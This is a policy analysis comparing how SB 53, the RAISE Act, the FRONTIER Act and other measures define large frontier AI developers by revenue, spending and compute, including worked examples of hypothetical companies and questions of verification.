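A smaller lab takes on fairly little legal risk by voluntarily publishing a safety framework. Only large frontier developers must comply with their frameworks, so a smaller lab would not breach that duty by missing its own deadline for a safety test. But a deceptive promise could still violate California's Unfair Competition Law and, if the lab had trained a frontier model, SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

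The closest example from 2026 is Thinking Machines' decision to wait for external safety tests, though one round of testing is much less than a standing framework. The decision shows that a new lab will sometimes do safety work voluntarily, but it doesn't show that SB 53 encouraged that work.

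## Would a different measure of size work better?

A test that a developer could meet through either its revenue or its spending on AI would probably identify well-funded developers better than SB 53's revenue test does, but it would be harder to calculate and check. No measure of company size would cover the capable models that some developers now train with fewer than 10^26 operations, because the size test only matters for developers with a model above that threshold.

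### What does California's review have to consider?

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists three practical aims for the Department of Technology's yearly review of SB 53's definitions. Developers should know whether they meet the definitions before they train or deploy a model, working this out should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer.

Early notice and easy checking can conflict. A developer knows its training budget before anyone else does, so a test based on planned spending gives early notice but is hard for outsiders to check. Audited accounts are easier to check, but they appear only after the year has ended.

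The department must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align its recommendation with that definition, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and it had apparently not published them by early December 2026. The state's register of agency reports showed no filing in August (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

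California's Government Operations Agency published a separate report on AI safety in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. If the legislature applied those standards to every developer, the size test would matter much less.

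Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes SB 53 for lacking "updateability", because only the legislature can act on the recommendations. It also notes that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. The legislature therefore has regular chances to act on a recommendation. Congress passes far fewer laws, so the same arrangement would work worse in a federal statute.

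*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, includes the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape for years how California manages AI risk.

### What other size tests are there?

The table shows the main alternatives. Each row gives the developer size at which the heavier duties apply, or any duties if the proposal has only one tier.

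| Law or proposal | Size test | Period |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Revenue above $500 million | Preceding calendar year |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Revenue above $500 million | Preceding calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier (July 2026) | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Preceding 36 months |
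| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Preceding 36 months |
| Anthropic's framework (July 2025) | Revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion | One year |
| Michigan House Bill 4668 | At least $100 million in spending, including $5 million on one model | Past year |

Illinois copied the existing test. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the thresholds in Illinois's SB 315 "materially identical" to those of the other two states. SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's amended Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

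Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan also began with California's figure in their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered it on 4 June. The draft defined even an ordinary "frontier developer" as having revenue above $50 million in the preceding calendar year, so a lab with no revenue would have fallen outside the definition, whatever it had spent. Because the draft would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, such a lab might have lost its duties under SB 53 without gaining any federal ones.

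Anthropic's framework, the source of the $100 million figure that California briefly used in 2025, suggested two measures of size. One was annual revenue on the order of $100 million, and the other was research and development or capital expenditures on the order of $1 billion a year. Anthropic described both as examples it had discussed internally. The framework joined them with "or", which leaves it a little unclear whether meeting either test would have been enough or whether Anthropic meant lawmakers to pick one. The Assembly committee adopted only the revenue test. If it had adopted both, joined by "or", SB 53 could have covered a lab that spent $1 billion a year and had no revenue.

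Michigan's House Bill 4668, introduced in 2025, differs most from California's approach. The Reason Foundation says it has no compute threshold, so a company could be covered without training a model above 10^26 operations.

### How does the FRONTIER Act measure size?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines frontier developers without a size test, then sorts them by revenue and spending together. A large developer must publish a risk framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows the framework. A very large developer must also retain a licensed organization to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes this additional requirement as the core of the bill.

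The FRONTIER Act's spending total includes money for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, so it is much broader than the compute cost in New York's original Act. For the lab described earlier, whose final run cost $90 million, the total would be up to $220 million because it also includes experiments, failed runs and staff.

Counting spending on security and evaluation toward a lab's size seems like a mistake. A lab that had spent $990 million could be classified as large after spending another $10 million on safety tests. Few labs would skip safety tests for that reason, but Congress could avoid the problem by leaving those costs out.

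The total also includes spending on AI other than frontier models. A retailer might spend $300 million a year for three years on software that predicts demand and recommends products, and $150 million on training one frontier model. Its total would be $1.05 billion, making it a large frontier developer mostly because of its spending on demand and recommendation software.

Equipment creates another oddity, because the bill counts spending when a company pays or incurs it, whatever its accounts do with the cost afterwards. Suppose a lab with enough revenue starts work in January 2027, spends $15 million a month on AI development, and buys $600 million of training chips that March:

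- By the end of March 2029 it has spent 27 × $15 million + $600 million = $1.005 billion, so it becomes large on 1 April 2029.
- On 1 April 2030 the chip purchase is more than 36 months old. The total falls to 36 × $15 million = $540 million, and the lab is no longer large.

The lab would count as large for exactly one year, even though its monthly spending stayed the same and it might still be using the same chips.

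#### What does the revenue condition add?

Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said it would focus on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and not on startups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. He favoured tying coverage to substantial investment in AI research and development. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office likewise describes the higher tiers as "keyed to" AI development spending.

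The $50 million revenue condition works against that aim. A frontier developer must also meet the spending test to count as large, so the revenue condition exempts only developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years but had less than $50 million in revenue. SB 53 also leaves these well-funded newcomers in its lower tier.

One argument for the condition is that a lab with few customers can't spread a faulty model very widely. This is reasonable for accidents after release, but it does little to address theft of the model or an unreleased model escaping the lab's control. Such a lab also can't plausibly claim that the duties are unaffordable. If they cost $5 million a year, that is 1.5 percent of the $333 million a year it must have spent on average to reach $1 billion.

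The federal bill's definitions don't settle whether interest counts as revenue. If it does, the condition might exempt almost nobody. At 4 percent, a lab would need an average of only about $417 million in the bank to earn $50 million in interest over three years. A court would probably exclude interest, as it would under SB 53. The ambiguity affects very few developers in California, but under the federal bill it could decide the status of almost every pre-revenue lab.

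The affiliate rule has a more obvious drafting problem. SB 53 covers companies that control each other directly or through intermediaries, but all three parts of the FRONTIER Act's definition mention only control through an intermediary. Read literally, the definition includes a retailer that owns a lab through a holding company but excludes one that owns the lab directly. The sponsors presumably didn't intend this. The June draft has the same wording.

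#### Who could change the thresholds?

A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the FRONTIER Act's thresholds at least every two years. The official could raise the thresholds for operations, revenue or spending by regulation, but couldn't lower them.

Letting the official raise the thresholds makes sense if cheaper chips bring many unremarkable models above 10^26 operations. The official could also adjust the dollar amounts for inflation, which no California agency can do under SB 53. But the bill tells the official to aim for thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. If better algorithms let a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations pose that risk, the official would need to lower the threshold to cover it but would have no power to do so.

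Allowing a regulator only to raise the thresholds protects companies if the regulator wants to expand its own authority. Allowing it to lower them as well, but only to a fixed minimum of, say, 10^25 operations, would keep some of that protection without assuming that the current figures can only be too low.

#### Where does the bill stand?

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. They developed it as part of the Great American AI Act framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The House referred it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of 9 September.

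Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor, wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill that month. Committee approval would not have guaranteed quick progress. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The FRONTIER Act was still pending in early December.

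### How would the tests treat five companies?

The table applies three tests to five imaginary companies. "Basic" means the company is a frontier developer but not a large one. "Outside" means it has no duties. The results depend on three assumptions: each distilled model came from another company's undistilled frontier model, the lab without revenue earns no interest that counts as revenue, and the retailer spends little on AI beyond its one training run.

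| Company | SB 53 | Original RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab with $20 billion in revenue last year, $30 billion in AI spending over three years and a $400 million frontier run | Large | Large | Very large |
| Lab with no revenue, $3 billion in AI spending over three years and a $250 million frontier run | Basic | Large | Basic |
| Retailer with $40 billion in revenue and a $150 million frontier run | Large | Large | Basic |
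| Company with $60 million in revenue and seventeen $6 million distilled models, each below 10^26 operations | Outside | Large | Outside |
| Lab with $20 billion in revenue and $15 billion in AI spending over three years, whose undistilled models are all below 10^26 operations | Outside | Outside | Outside |

SB 53 requires the department to aim for an upper tier of "well-resourced" frontier developers. By that standard, both the lab without revenue and the retailer belong in it. SB 53 includes only the retailer, the original RAISE Act includes both, and the FRONTIER Act includes neither.

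The retailer is harder to judge by Franklin's aim of focusing on a few leading AI companies. One $150 million run hardly makes it a leader in AI, so the FRONTIER Act's result for the retailer is defensible. The Act's treatment of the lab without revenue is much harder to defend, because a company that spent $3 billion on AI in three years is clearly trying to reach the frontier.

The FRONTIER Act would still impose more on developers in its basic tier than California does. Every frontier developer would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt. A developer of any size could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation of the transparency and reporting rules. The government could also order any frontier developer to suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. These rules would apply to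 the lab without revenue, but it wouldn't have to write a framework, hire an auditor or send the government regular summaries of the risks of internal use.

The company with the distilled models has the strongest case for being exempted. It has spent $102 million on compute, so it isn't poor, but $5 million a year in compliance costs would be more than 8 percent of its revenue. Its models might be very capable or fairly ordinary, and no one could tell which from their cost or the company's revenue.

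The last company shows the limits of all three tests. It is as rich as the established lab and its models may be just as good, but it has no duties because it hasn't used more than 10^26 operations to train any of them.

Michigan's test has no compute threshold, so it would cover that company. It would also cover the other four if they did their training within the past year. But $100 million a year is a low threshold for a test that doesn't measure what the models can do. A company that spent $5 million each on 20 modest models would have the same status as one that spent $100 million on a single frontier run. A higher threshold, such as the $1 billion a year that Ball and Ramakrishnan used as an illustration, would avoid most of this problem while still covering the rich lab with smaller models.

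### Can a developer know its status before training?

The original RAISE Act did best on this criterion because a developer could estimate its compute cost in advance, though the estimate might be wrong if a training run took longer than planned.

SB 53 gives a developer certainty about its tier only until the end of the calendar year. Suppose a lab starts training in October 2027 and expects to release the model in March 2028. It knows its tier for 2027, but its tier at release depends on its total 2027 revenue, with three months of the year left. A lab expecting $200 million can be confident of its tier at release, but one expecting $490 million can't.

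The FRONTIER Act recalculates a developer's size on the first day of every month, but the total covers 36 months, so a developer can estimate its status in advance. On 1 April, for example, it already has figures for 34 of the months that will determine its status on 1 June. A developer also has 90 days after first becoming large to publish a framework, whereas SB 53 has no such grace period.

Monthly recalculation also reduces the lag for a lab whose sales grow quickly. The lab in the earlier example, which released its first model in January 2027 and took in $2 billion that year, becomes large under SB 53 only in January 2028. If the FRONTIER Act had already been in force for over a year and the lab had spent $1 billion on AI, the lab would pass $50 million in sales during January 2027 and become large on 1 February, about 11 months earlier. Its framework would be due by 2 May. Monthly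 recalculation helps only after sales begin, however, so a lab that trains and uses models internally for years without selling them would never reach the large tier.

### Which test is simplest?

Revenue is the simplest measure for most companies because they already calculate it for investors and tax returns. The disputes about partner sales and control matter only to companies with revenue fairly close to $500 million.

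The original RAISE Act required an operations count and a cost for each model. Both are easy enough to work out for a developer with one large training run, and nobody has to decide how to classify salaries or office rent. Only distilled models complicate the calculation.

The FRONTIER Act's test is the most complicated. A company has to add up three years of revenue and AI spending across all its affiliates, and decide how much of each cost is "attributable" to AI development. Google would know that it is very large without an exact figure. A carmaker with a self-driving division might need one, since much of its engineering involves AI software.

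The difficulty usually comes from resources that serve two purposes. Suppose a lab buys $1.6 billion of chips to train models and answer customers' questions. It meets the $1 billion condition for development spending if it attributes 70 percent of the cost to training ($1.12 billion), but not if it attributes 55 percent ($880 million). The lab has to choose a percentage when it buys the chips, although it may not know how it will use them two years later. The Under Secretary could publish a standard method, but the bill's rulemaking section doesn't specifically require one.

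This complexity is less serious than it would be in an ordinary business law, because only frontier developers need to do the calculation. A company that can account for a training run costing over $100 million can also pay someone to calculate its total AI spending.

### How could anyone check?

An auditor could calculate the spending figure from a lab's cloud bills, purchase orders for chips, and payroll records showing who works on research. The auditor could then compare the lab's allocation of shared chips with logs of the jobs that ran on them. US tax rules already require companies to identify research and software-development costs, which would provide a starting point, although those costs include plenty of work unrelated to AI.

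New York's original test would have required less evidence. The state could have asked how many chips the final training run used, how long they ran and which published prices the developer applied. It wouldn't have needed the developer's private contracts, because the test valued compute at market rates. Outsiders can also make some estimates this way, as with Thinking Machines' Inkling. A developer that publishes nothing about its training would be much harder to check.

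Outsiders can't measure a private company's AI spending precisely, but they can sometimes work out the most it could have spent. If a lab with no revenue or debt has raised $800 million in total, it can't have spent $1 billion. A public company whose research and capital spending over three years totals less than $1 billion can't have spent $1 billion on AI development either, unless it records some of the relevant costs elsewhere. These checks are better for ruling companies out than for showing that they meet the test, since a lab that has raised $7 billion may still have most of it in the bank.

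The FRONTIER Act makes little use of the evidence that an auditor could examine. The disclosure statement must list a large developer's owners, offices and contacts, but not its revenue or spending. The annual audit checks whether the developer follows its safety framework. A lab that spent $1.1 billion but wrongly concluded that it had spent $950 million would file no statement and hire no auditor. The bill would fine the lab $10,000 a day for working on a frontier model without a current statement, but only if someone noticed the mistake.

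SB 53 has a similar weakness, because a private developer doesn't have to tell the state its revenue. Either law could fix this by requiring every frontier developer to send the regulator a confidential annual statement of its size, certified by an accounting firm. The regulator could publish each developer's tier without revealing the figures, which would let the public learn that a small frontier developer exists. The statement would cost small developers some money, but not much compared with a run of 10^26 operations.

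### Should either revenue or spending be enough?

California could keep its $500 million revenue test and also count a frontier developer as large if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. This would put the established lab, the lab without revenue and the retailer in the upper tier. The company with seventeen distilled models and the lab with smaller models would stay outside it, because neither has trained a frontier model.

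The alternative test would create extra accounting work mainly for the companies whose status is in doubt. Companies with revenue above $500 million would already count as large, so they wouldn't need to calculate their AI spending. Only frontier developers with less revenue would have to, and there are probably very few of those now.

Spending is also a flawed measure of resources, because money a lab has already spent can't pay for compliance. A lab could spend $1 billion, fail to find customers and be close to bankruptcy by the time it counts as large. But if it can still afford to train or operate a frontier model, it can probably afford a few safety staff. A lab short of money may also be tempted to cut back on security, which is a reason to want more information about it.

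The best argument against a new test is that California, New York and Illinois now share one. The Reason Foundation warns that the patchwork of state laws will become harder to comply with if five or ten more states write their own definitions, and it recommends following common national and international standards. This concern is fair for definitions of a frontier model, which affect every duty, but weaker for an additional size test. A lab that counted as large only in California would have to write one framework, which it could reuse if its revenue later made it large in the other two states.

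If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its current definitions, the department would have to consider recommending the same combination of revenue and spending for SB 53. The department could reasonably reject the $50 million revenue condition, because exempting a lab that has spent $3 billion is hard to reconcile with a tier for "well-resourced" developers. But if the federal law also stopped California from imposing new transparency duties, the department might have little left to decide.
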